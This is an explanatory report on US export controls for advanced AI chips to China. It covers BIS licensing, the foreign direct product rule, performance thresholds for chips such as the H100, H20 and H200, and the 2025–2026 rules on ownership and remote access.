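# Protecting advanced AI chips from theft and foreign acquisition: export controls and what AI firms owe for them

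## AI chips and the laws that control their export

An advanced AI chip is a processor for training or running large artificial intelligence (AI) models. The American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. Since October 2022 the United States has required anyone sending such chips to China and some other countries to get a government licence first, because they can serve a rival's armed forces as well as its businesses. This kind of requirement is called an export control. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that handles goods with both civilian and military uses, writes and enforces the rules.

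### What the chips do and who makes them

A large AI model is a long list of numbers, and training or running it means repeatedly multiplying large tables of numbers. An ordinary computer processor has a few dozen cores that work through varied tasks one after another, while an AI chip has thousands of small arithmetic units that do the same multiplication on different numbers at once. The most common type, the graphics processing unit (GPU), was first made for video games, which need similar arithmetic. The arithmetic units have to wait if data reaches them too slowly, so makers mount stacks of fast memory, called high-bandwidth memory, right beside the processor.

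Training a leading AI model takes far more than one chip. Nvidia's H200, a chip from 2024, performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second on 16-bit numbers at its peak, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. At the practical rate, a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a size that the largest models had reached by 2025, would take a single H200 nearly 8,000 years. A hundred thousand of them, sharing the work perfectly, would need 29 days. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, also fills 2,000 gigabytes of memory. An H200 holds 141, so storing the model alone takes fifteen chips. Operators therefore pack the chips into servers, usually eight to a machine, and wire thousands of servers together so that they can exchange results many times a second. Export controls must therefore take quantity into account. A few smuggled chips are of some use to a university laboratory,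 but a serious competitor to the leading AI labs needs tens of thousands, along with a building and a power supply for them.

Most firms that design AI chips hire other companies to make them. Nvidia and its American rival AMD design chips and sell the finished product, while Google designs chips mainly for its own data centres. All three rely on TSMC, which prints the circuits onto silicon wafers with machines from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply the memory stacks. TSMC or a specialist packaging firm joins the processor and memory, and companies such as Foxconn, Dell and Supermicro build the packaged chips into servers.

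Most advanced AI chips go to cloud firms such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, which own data centres and rent out computing power. AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which build the models, rent much of the computing power they use. Google is a chipmaker, a cloud firm and an AI lab, but different companies usually fill these roles. A chip's owner and its user may also be in different countries.

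### How licensing works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the legal basis for U.S. controls on AI chip exports. It covers "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military applications; an older statute covers weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) describes a decades-long effort to balance national security against the competitiveness of American exporters, and the Act reflects both concerns. Its text, in the U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* (2019), allows the government to use controls "only after full consideration of the impact on the economy" and only to the extent necessary. The Act's purposes include American military superiority and a stronger defence industry. Congress also acknowledged in it that controls by one country alone are generally less effective on goods that buyers can easily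 get elsewhere.

The Act defines "export" to include the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, as well as shipment out of the country. A "reexport" moves an item from one foreign country to another. An "in-country transfer" changes the user or the use within a single foreign country, so a server lawfully exported to Malaysia stays under US law when its owner sells it to another firm there. In 2009, BIS took the position that renting out a chip's computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. BIS did not narrow that position until November 2026.

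BIS fills in the detail through the Export Administration Regulations. A company that wants to ship a server works through them in roughly this order:

1. It establishes whether the item comes under US jurisdiction. Anything in the United States or of US origin does, and so do many goods from foreign factories.
2. It looks for the item on the Commerce Control List, where every type of controlled good has a code. Advanced AI chips have the code 3A090, and computers that contain them 4A090. Measures of performance decide whether a particular chip belongs there.
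3. It checks the destination against BIS's country groups. Country Group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo, includes China, and for this purpose China includes Hong Kong.
4. It checks the buyer, and the other parties to the deal, against the Entity List.
5. It considers what the buyer will do with the goods, since some uses, such as certain supercomputers, call for a licence of their own.
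6. If any of these steps produces a licence requirement, and no standing exception applies, it files an application with BIS and waits.

The Entity List is BIS's register of foreign companies, institutions and people that the government considers a threat to national security or foreign policy. A supplier generally needs a licence to send a listed party even ordinary goods that others in the same country could buy without one. The Chinese telecoms and chip company Huawei has been on the list since 2019. The country groups restrict buyers by location, while the Entity List restricts them by name. This makes the list precise but easy to evade, because a new company with a new name is not on it until BIS finds out and adds it.

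The Act also allows BIS to notify an individual company that a given export needs a licence, without using the lists. In April 2025 the government sent Nvidia such a notice for the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market under the earlier limits, and Nvidia took a charge of about $5.5 billion.

Companies apply for licences to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which reviews applications with other departments, chiefly State, Defense and Energy. They can approve an application, refuse it or attach conditions, and BIS can later suspend or revoke a licence. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse unless the applicant shows why its case should be an exception. Under case-by-case review, they start without a set answer and weigh the particular buyer, product and use. The government has wide discretion under both standards, but the choice of standard strongly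 affects whether companies apply. When BIS moved some chips for China to case-by-case review in January 2026, it forecast 100 more applications a year because, according to its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), "industry is more likely to submit licenses" under that standard. Counts of refused licences therefore understate the effect of a presumption of denial, since they leave out companies that were deterred from applying.

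### How US law reaches a chip from Taiwan

The foreign direct product rule brings an Nvidia chip under US law even if the chip is made in Taiwan, put into a server in Malaysia and sold to a buyer in a third country without ever entering the United States. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, section 734.9 of the regulations, a foreign-made item falls under US jurisdiction if it is the "direct product" of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant, or a major component of a plant, that is itself such a direct product.

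The second route reaches far beyond the United States because TSMC's plants depend on etching, deposition and inspection machines from the American firms Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. Chip designers nearly everywhere also use American design software. The rule can therefore cover a chip that a Chinese company designed and a Taiwanese company made, even if no American party is involved in the sale. When the rule does cover a chip, whether the seller needs a licence still depends on the chip's classification, destination, end use and end user, as it does for goods exported from California.

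BIS has issued several versions of the foreign direct product rule. An early one targeted only Huawei. In February 2022, BIS gathered the existing versions into section 734.9, as a notice in the Federal Register (2022) explains. Later that month it announced two more, against Russia and Belarus, less than a day after Russian troops crossed into Ukraine. Also that year, according to the training guide *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule*, BIS applied the rule to other Chinese organisations that it linked to advanced computing or weapons of mass destruction, marking them on the Entity List with a "footnote 4". The version for advanced computing chips now applies regardless of the chip's destination. BIS kept that worldwide scope in its November 2026 rule, which the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) treats as a major development.

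TSMC complies with the rule because it could not easily run an advanced plant without American machines, parts and servicing. A chip plant that replaced all of them would fall outside this part of the law, so China has a strong reason to build one.

This is why a few allied governments matter so much. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. The Dutch government has never allowed their export to China, and since September 2023 it has also required licences for some machines of the older generation. Japan, whose firms supply lithography, coating and cleaning equipment, began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. Taiwan added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to its own list of restricted buyers in June 2025. South Korea requires approval for exports of what it classes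 as national core technologies. US rules also directly affect South Korean memory makers, since the United States extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. The Dutch and Japanese controls mainly cover the means of making chips, while the American ones also cover the chips themselves.

### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from the usual duty to publish a draft and invite comments before a rule takes effect, so export controls can change overnight. BIS often issues an "interim final rule", which takes effect immediately, and collects comments afterwards.

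- October 7, 2022: BIS imposes the first broad controls on advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment for China.
- October 2023: BIS revises and widens those controls, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).
- December 2, 2024: BIS announces two new foreign direct product rules and adds 140 names to the Entity List, as the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* reports.
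- January 2025: the AI Diffusion Rule sets out a worldwide licensing system, which BIS says in May 2025 it will not enforce.
- January 2025: the Foundry Due Diligence Rule makes chip factories presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is a controlled one.
- January 15, 2026: BIS opens case-by-case review for China to chips up to about the level of the H200, five weeks after President Trump announced such sales in return for a 25% fee, a sequence set out on the legal news site JD Supra.
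- November 19, 2026: BIS extends the licence requirement to chips for data centres that serve Chinese-owned customers on a large scale, and formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an executive order of September 29 that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" in government use, so recent US papers write "super intelligence (SI)" where earlier ones wrote AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), for instance, calls the same hardware "super intelligence (SI) chips and servers". The State Department's instructions leave legal language and historical records unchanged, according to DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026), in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*, and some agencies still write AI, according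 to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. Outside government, the term usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond any human one.

### Two tasks under one word

Officials and companies speak of "protecting" American chips, and the word covers two quite different jobs.

Protecting AI chips can mean defending their owner against a thief. For example, burglars might empty a warehouse of servers, or an engineer might copy a chip design and take it to a competitor abroad. Because the owner bears the loss, it wants the state's help and has strong reason to report the crime and pay for its own locks, guards and network security.

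The other job is to stop an owner from selling to a forbidden buyer. The buyer will sometimes pay well over the list price, and the seller loses a sale if the state blocks it. Congress explicitly extended export controls to such sales. The U.S. Code requires the President to apply them "without regard to the nature of the underlying transaction", and its examples include purchase orders, joint ventures and a "voluntary decision". The seller has little commercial reason to investigate its customer, so the law has to create one through penalties. Forbidden sales are also harder to count than thefts because there is no victim to file a complaint.

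An engineer who carries a stolen chip design abroad probably breaks both trade-secret law and export law. More often, a case only appears to involve both theft and an export violation. A middleman who lies to a chipmaker about where its servers are going deceives the chipmaker but still pays it, and evades the government's restriction on the sale. This is diversion, and calling it theft wrongly suggests that the chipmaker bears the loss. Chipmakers benefit when the state catches thieves but lose revenue when it bars sales to some customers, while an AI lab that competes with Chinese labs may benefit from both. Any claim that AI firms owe the public something for the protection of their chips therefore has to specify which protection and which firms it means.

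## Which chips are controlled

Control entry 3A090 covers processors based on two measures, not by product name. Total processing performance (TPP) measures computing power, and performance density relates that power to the area of the silicon. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the full definitions. BIS amended its chip rules again in November 2026, but Morrison Foerster's summary lists no changes to the thresholds.

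### How BIS measures a chip

An AI chip spends most of its time on one small step: it multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The industry counts this "multiply-accumulate" step as two operations. The formula is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions, and the bit length is the size of the numbers it multiplies. Chipmakers' data sheets already count each step as two operations, so in practice an exporter multiplies the advertised trillions of operations per second by the bit length.

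The formula includes bit length because most chips can trade precision for speed. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers or 624 trillion on 8-bit numbers, and both come to a TPP of 4,992. If a chip's formats give different results, the highest one counts. Data sheets often also list a "sparse" speed, which assumes that the chip can skip half the entries in a table because they are zero. BIS ignores that figure, which would double the A100's calculated TPP.

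Performance density is TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the chip's logic dies (single pieces of silicon). The area includes only dies with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind found in nearly all advanced chips. Without the density test, a designer could split one powerful chip into several weaker ones for the buyer to recombine. A quarter of an Nvidia H100, for example, would have a TPP of about 3,960, below the main limit of 4,800. Its density would still be 19.4, the same as the whole chip's, so it would stay in the upper tier.

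| Tier | A chip belongs here if it has |
|---|---|
| Upper (3A090.a) | TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of 1,600 or more and density of 5.92 or more |
| Lower (3A090.b) | TPP from 2,400 to just under 4,800 and density from 1.6 to just under 5.92; or TPP of 1,600 or more and density from 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

A data-centre chip in the upper tier generally needs a licence to go to China. For a chip in the lower tier, the exporter can use a standing exception, which means notifying the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) beforehand and shipping if the government doesn't object. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres are outside both tiers if their total processing performance (TPP) is below 4,800, so most gaming cards are excluded. Above that threshold, exporters can use the same exception. Nvidia's RTX 4090 exceeded it with a TPP of about 5,285, and Nvidia then released a version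 for China, the RTX 4090 D, with 11% fewer cores.

A third paragraph, 3A090.c, covers high-bandwidth memory sold separately from a processor. The limit is a bandwidth of 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, and a recent memory stack reaches about 7.

The controls rely on honest specifications, because the regulation uses the highest speed the maker advertises and a designer could understate it. To guard against this, an advanced chip is presumed to be controlled under the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. An approved designer can rebut that presumption with a data sheet, and the factory or an approved packaging firm can rebut it by attesting that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors (the A100 has 54 billion). Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), designers in countries where AI chips need a licence have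 fewer of these options. Designers from Taiwan and some allied countries can rely on a provisional status for now, and in April the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) gave them until December 31, 2026 to apply for full approval.

### Six chips against the limits

The table applies the formula to six data-centre chips, using the makers' published speeds for 16-bit numbers without sparsity. The last column covers the two performance limits in the January 2026 rule for China: a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second (GB/s).

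| Chip | Trillions of operations per second | TPP | Density | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Tier | Under both 2026 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 (80 GB) | 312 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 2,039 | Upper | Yes |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 3,350 | Upper | Yes |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 | None | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 4,800 | Upper | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | 20,912 | about 9 | 6,000 | Upper | Yes |
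| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 2,250 | 36,000 | about 22 | 8,000 | Upper | No |

The densities of the MI325X and B200 rest on outside estimates of die area, but TPP alone puts both chips in the upper tier.

Several of these chips are very close to a control threshold. The A100's TPP is 4% above the 4,800 threshold, and the MI325X's is less than half a percent below 21,000, so BIS seems to have had particular products in mind when it set the thresholds. Nvidia, by contrast, designed the H20 to fit the rule. Its TPP is 32 points short of 2,400, so it does not meet one of the lower-tier tests. The other test requires a density of 3.2, and the H20 reaches only 2.9 because Nvidia kept the H100's large die, 814 square millimetres, and disabled much of its computing power, while the disabled silicon still counts as area. On a die smaller than 740 square millimetres, the same performance would have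 put the H20 in the lower tier.

### The chips Nvidia designed for China

The US government first restricted these chips in late August 2022 through letters to Nvidia and AMD, as Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022) recounts. It published a general rule in October. That rule covered a chip only if it had the equivalent of at least 4,800 TPP (total processing performance) and could exchange data with other chips at 600 GB/s or more. The government wanted to stop buyers from linking chips into a supercomputer.

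Nvidia responded by slowing the links between chips. The A800, announced in November 2022, was an A100 with its links cut to 400 GB/s, and the H800 of 2023 was an H100 with slower links. Both did AI arithmetic as fast as the originals, and Nvidia could sell them in China without a licence. The Chinese lab DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s in about 57 days. Its engineers scheduled the work so that the chips kept calculating while data was in transit, which recovered much of the speed lost to the slower links.

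In October 2023 BIS removed link speed from the definition and added performance density, the National Law Review reported. *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes the purpose as closing loopholes. The A800 and H800 fell into the upper tier on TPP alone. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has 15% of the H100's TPP. The H20 has more memory than the H100 (96 gigabytes against 80), and its memory is about a fifth faster, but the new definition did not test memory size or speed.

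Memory speed matters because language models generate text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. If a model has 70 billion parameters at one byte each and serves a single user, the chip reads 70 gigabytes per token, which limits an H100 to 48 tokens a second and an H20 to 57. The arithmetic takes only about 140 billion operations per token, so even the H20 could produce over 2,000 tokens a second if the data arrived in time. Its arithmetic units are idle most of the time, so Nvidia could remove most of them without slowing this kind of work.

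Operators reduce the bottleneck by serving many users at once, so that the chip produces a token for each of them every time it reads the parameters. With this model, the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 simultaneous users and the H100 at about 295. The H100 is therefore much faster again in a busy data centre, although long conversations reduce its lead because the chip must also read each user's text so far separately. The H20 was poor for training large models from scratch but good for running them. The distinction between training and running has become less clear since labs began using reinforcement learning, in which a model generates large numbers of answers and learns from those that score well.

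The government closed this gap by letter too. Its April 2025 notice to Nvidia required a licence for the H20 and for any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. AMD needed licences for the MI308, its own chip for China. Nvidia's charge for unsold stock and commitments was $4.5 billion, less than it first estimated, because it found a use for some of the materials.

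Three months later the government reversed itself and told Nvidia that it would grant licences. It began granting them in August in return for 15% of the sales. By then Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying the chip. Nvidia's H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October.

### The January 2026 rule

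The January 2026 rule left 3A090 unchanged but revised how officials judge license applications for China and Macau. A chip now qualifies for case-by-case review if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) gives the H200 and MI325X as examples. In it, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the bureau, argues that selling the H200 under controlled conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

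The exporter must also meet a list of conditions, which the Bureau of Industry and Security set out in the rule itself:

- **Availability.** The chip was already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reads this as excluding models designed solely for export, which would rule out another H20.
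- **American supply.** The sale will not delay any order from a customer in the United States, and it will not use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for such customers.
- **Volume.** The total TPP of the product shipped to China and Macau stays within 50% of the total shipped to American customers for use at home since the chip's launch.
- **Users.** No military, intelligence or weapons user, and no company on the Entity List, will get the chips or use them over a network. The buyer must have procedures for screening its own customers, and the exporter must name any intended cloud customers from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.
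- **Security.** The exporter describes the physical security at the site where the chips will go.
- **Testing.** An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States checks each shipment there before it leaves. It can test a sample of its own choosing.

Because of the testing condition, a chip from Taiwan has to pass through the United States on its way to China, and the United States can charge a 25% import tariff on it. Morgan Lewis notes that the President tied this tariff to the government's planned share of H200 sales.

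The volume cap still allows large exports. If American customers had bought a million H200s, Chinese customers could buy 500,000. At 40% of their peak speed, those chips could complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about six days. The cap also applies to each product separately, so an exporter could reach the limit for one chip and then export another.

In other respects the rule was narrow, covering only direct exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. The presumption of denial still applied, for example, to sending a chip already in Malaysia on to China, or to filling an order from a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore.

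### What has reached China

The US approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China well before deliveries. Kessler pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to three unnamed people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. By mid-July 2026, more Chinese buyers had licences, according to Li's *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026). Yet Kessler told a House committee on July 14 that there had been only "minimal exports" of H200s to China, as quoted in AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). That assessment included Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026).

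Larger shipments followed within weeks. Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported on August 19 that the internet companies ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, and that a few other firms might soon get similar numbers. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* attributes the change to Beijing relaxing its block on imports. For part of 2026, then, China was blocking chips that the American government had agreed to let Nvidia sell there.

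The licences are understood to allow each company much more than that, up to 100,000 chips, though most must stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Tom's Hardware reports that the chips kept outside the mainland would be in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them. At the same 40% of peak speed, 10,000 H200s would take more than nine months to complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, while 100,000 in one place would take about a month.

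### Can a limit on each chip work?

Both figures are for the same chip, and 3A090 does not limit how many a buyer may have. It also excludes data-centre chips with a TPP below 1,600, so in principle a designer could split an H100's performance across ten smaller chips that fall outside both tiers.

A buyer who settles for weaker chips needs more of them to do the same work. Matching the TPP of one H100 takes 6.7 H20s, which together draw nearly four times as much electricity and need more servers, cables and floor space. The chips also lose more time waiting for data from one another. These costs are heavy, but a determined company can bear them. Huawei sells a system that links 384 of its own processors and has more computing power than Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell rack, but uses roughly four times as much electricity. For serving a few users at a time, one H20 does the work of one H100, so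 the buyer needs no extra chips. A limit on each chip therefore makes a large computing project more expensive without ruling it out, and the added expense depends on whether the limit covers the feature that the work needs.

Supporters of a fixed limit can argue that it is simple to apply, because an exporter can classify a chip from its data sheet and a customs officer can check the answer. The limit also becomes stricter as chips improve, without any new decision. When BIS set the 4,800 limit in 2022, Nvidia's best chip was at 3.3 times the limit, while a B200 is at 7.5 times. But the limit also covers more and more ordinary products over time, as it did with the RTX 4090, and American firms lose a growing share of the market for chips that are no longer exceptional.

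A moving limit would keep buyers in China a set distance behind the best chips. In January 2026, Kessler argued more generally that controls "should evolve with changes in technology". The ceiling of 21,000 is more than four times the old limit and about 58% of a B200's TPP. If BIS raised it with each generation, American firms could keep selling their older models, and Chinese developers would have less reason to abandon Nvidia's software. But buyers can accumulate computing power. The H200 has 44% of a B200's performance, so a buyer can make up the difference by ordering 2.3 times as many. Last year's purchases also keep working after this year's arrive, so the buyer's total could grow quickly even if the gap between individual chips stayed constant.

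A limit on total quantity comes closest to what the controls are meant to prevent, because large training runs depend on the total. The 50% cap is only a partial limit of this kind, because it grows with American sales and has no absolute ceiling. In November 2026, BIS went further and limited the computing power that a data centre can provide to Chinese-owned companies without a licence to 12 million TPP, or about 760 H200s. Quantity limits are much harder to enforce than limits on a chip's specifications, because BIS would have to know how many chips each buyer already has, including smuggled ones, and which apparently separate buyers have the same owner. They also give little protection against military uses that need only a few good chips, so they could supplement a limit on each chip but not safely replace it.

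## What counts as foreign acquisition: place, ownership and remote use

To limit a rival's computing power, BIS must decide which chips count as the rival's. A server in Malaysia might belong to a Malaysian company but be used only to train a model for a laboratory in Beijing. US rules now apply three tests to such a case. BIS added each new test to cover cases that the earlier ones missed.

| Test | What the exporter must find out | In force since | A case it misses |
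|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Which country the chip is going to | October 2022 | A Chinese company's subsidiary buys chips in Malaysia |
| Ownership | Where the buyer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters | November 2023 | A Chinese company rents chips from a Malaysian owner |
| Use | Whose work the chips will do | November 2026 | A Chinese company rents a few hundred chips in each of several unconnected data centres |

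The ownership and use tests both cover companies headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5, as well as companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. These include Russian, Iranian and Cuban companies, but Chinese ones are the main target.

### From place to ownership

Under the October 2022 controls, an exporter needed a licence to send an advanced chip to China but generally not to Malaysia, even if the buyer there was the local branch of a Chinese internet company. The branch could install the chips in Malaysia and let engineers in China use them remotely.

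BIS announced new rules on October 17, 2023, that took effect a month later, according to Covington's *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023). The rules required a licence for chip sales to a Chinese company's subsidiary wherever it operated. An exporter therefore has to trace a buyer's ownership up to its ultimate parent. If a Singaporean buyer belongs to a Cayman Islands holding company owned by a group in Hangzhou, the sale needs a licence even though nobody who signed the contract has a Chinese address.

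Ownership is harder to check than a delivery address, and companies can rearrange it. A Chinese investor with a minority stake is not normally a parent company, and a start-up can move its headquarters to Singapore while most of its engineers stay in China. An ownership test also does not cover anyone who uses chips without owning them.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS extended the place test to the whole world. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any foreign country. It also put a new control on the weights of some of the most advanced closed AI models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model.

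Exceptions would have let much of the trade continue, on terms that depended on where a company was located and headquartered. The rule's text, which AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces, let companies based in a listed group of allied countries receive chips there without a licence once they signed a certificate. A separate exception for small orders let a single buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s.

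Larger orders from outside the allied group were subject to quotas. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, companies with the broadest approval could put no more than 25% of their AI computing power outside the allied countries, and had to keep the share in any one non-allied country below 7%. Companies from most non-allied countries could each apply to buy the equivalent of up to 320,000 advanced GPUs through 2027.

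The Diffusion Rule also covered some renting. Companies that signed the certificate promised not to rent out the chips to customers from outside the allied group for training the most advanced models. BIS also added requests for such rentals to its list of "red flags", the warning signs that oblige a seller to investigate. It reasoned that a customer who trains a model on rented chips will probably want to take the weights home, which is easy because they are digital. If the customer exported them without a licence, the cloud firm might have helped to break the law.

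American chipmakers and several partner governments objected to the rule. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, which took eighteen months.

### The subsidiary gap of 2025 and 2026

That announcement unintentionally made it unclear whether BIS would still enforce the 2023 ownership test for Chinese subsidiaries abroad. The test was originally in section 744.23 of the regulations, which deals with particular users and uses. As the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) explains, the Diffusion Rule moved the part covering the most powerful chips into section 742.6 and merged it with the new worldwide requirement. That part of the older test was therefore inside the newer text when BIS said it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule's new requirements.

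One reading, which BIS adopted in guidance published on May 31, 2026, is that sales to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia needed a licence throughout. BIS said that the ownership requirement predated the Diffusion Rule and that the promise of non-enforcement did not cover sales involving companies headquartered in China or the other listed places. It presented this as a clarification of existing law, which implies that any such unlicensed sales during the previous year were violations.

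The other reading is that an exporter could reasonably have sold without a licence. For the most powerful chips, the only provision requiring one was a paragraph from the Diffusion Rule, which BIS had told exporters it was setting aside. BIS left the question open for a year, and even then it did not require genuine data-centre operators to stop using or servicing the chips they already had. That would be lenient treatment for equipment that everyone knew to be illegal.

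BIS's reading of the text is stronger, because the requirement stayed in the regulations and an agency does not repeal a rule by declining to enforce it. The exporters have a stronger case that the government could not fairly punish them. Crowell & Moring evidently sees some risk of penalties, since it advises companies with possible past violations to consider whether to report themselves.

Nvidia may never have been able to claim that it was confused about the requirement. *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that an Nvidia official told Reuters the Commerce Department had already notified the company of it by letter. Such a letter binds only the company that receives it, so a server maker or distributor without one could still have claimed to be confused.

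Nobody has published a count of the chips involved. According to Tolomia, a source in the chip supply chain put the number in the hundreds of thousands, but a single unnamed source is weak evidence for a figure that large. An anonymous paper that circulated in Washington before the guidance warned that "the floodgates have quietly opened". If the source's estimate is right, and the chips were about as powerful as the H200, the total is several times what Chinese customers are known to have received under the licensed H200 sales.

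### Why renting was not an export

Even if BIS had enforced the ownership test perfectly, a Chinese lab could still have rented the same chips. In 2014 BIS reaffirmed its 2009 position that renting was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The customer receives the results of a calculation, but the chip stays where it is and no controlled software or technology is transferred. In 2009 the question was about ordinary business computing, and few people would have considered a rented server a strategic asset.

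BIS knew about the gap well before it acted. In October 2023 it acknowledged that its powers over the training of large AI models were incomplete and asked for comments, according to Gibson Dunn's *In three new rules BIS continues efforts to reshape global semiconductor supply* (2023). Meanwhile, Chinese companies reportedly leased computing power in South-east Asia, where data centres could legally hold chips that exporters could not send to China.

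Congress has considered going further than BIS. In 2025 Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. He argued that cloud services gave China "a real tool to sidestep" chip restrictions, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The House has passed the bill, but it is not yet law.

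### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its own rule on November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later. BIS says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, which is unusual for a technical export rule.

The new section, 744.24, requires a licence to send or transfer a chip to a data centre that will provide "significant" computing power to a Chinese company. It does not make renting an export. The control still applies to the chip, and the rental only determines whether the chip needs a licence. The requirement therefore applies to data centres abroad. If a Chinese company rents chips inside the United States, no chip is exported, so a law like Lawler's would be needed to cover the arrangement.

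The location of the data centre otherwise makes no difference. The rule applies "wherever located", so a data centre in Japan or Germany is covered if it has customers that trigger the rule. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes the restrictions more narrowly, as covering data centres in countries under US arms embargoes.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. Operators have to count both the computing power they rent out themselves and what they provide indirectly, for instance through a reseller. They also have to combine what they provide across "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. Otherwise an operator could stay under the threshold by splitting one large cluster between two connected buildings. It is less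 clear whether several unrelated Chinese customers at one site share a single allowance. BIS refers to "an entity" in one passage and "companies" in another, so a cautious operator would count those customers together.

A seller needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the forbidden use at the time of the sale. Export law defines knowledge broadly to include awareness that the use is highly probable, and officials can infer it when a seller has deliberately avoided finding out. BIS also expects data centres, chip factories and exporters to do "robust due diligence" on their customers' direct and indirect owners. Chipmakers and server makers therefore have to ask about their customers' customers.

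The licence requirement continues after the sale. Suppose a data centre buys chips to serve European banks and two years later rents them to a Chinese AI lab. Under the rule, this change of use is a new transfer, and the operator or owner must get a licence for it, even if it bought the chips second-hand and never dealt with the original exporter. The requirement also applies if the chips are built into a foreign-made server, because the usual exemption from US law for foreign products with a small share of American content does not apply here.

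BIS treated data centres that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies separately. They must obtain a licence within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Whether they meet the deadline therefore depends partly on how quickly BIS works. The restrictions would affect their supply of new chips, which is the main thing the United States controls once the old ones are abroad. BIS also made assertions about whether such deployments had been lawful in the past, which Morrison Foerster calls "contestable". The opinions of 2009 and 2014 are an obvious reason to contest them.

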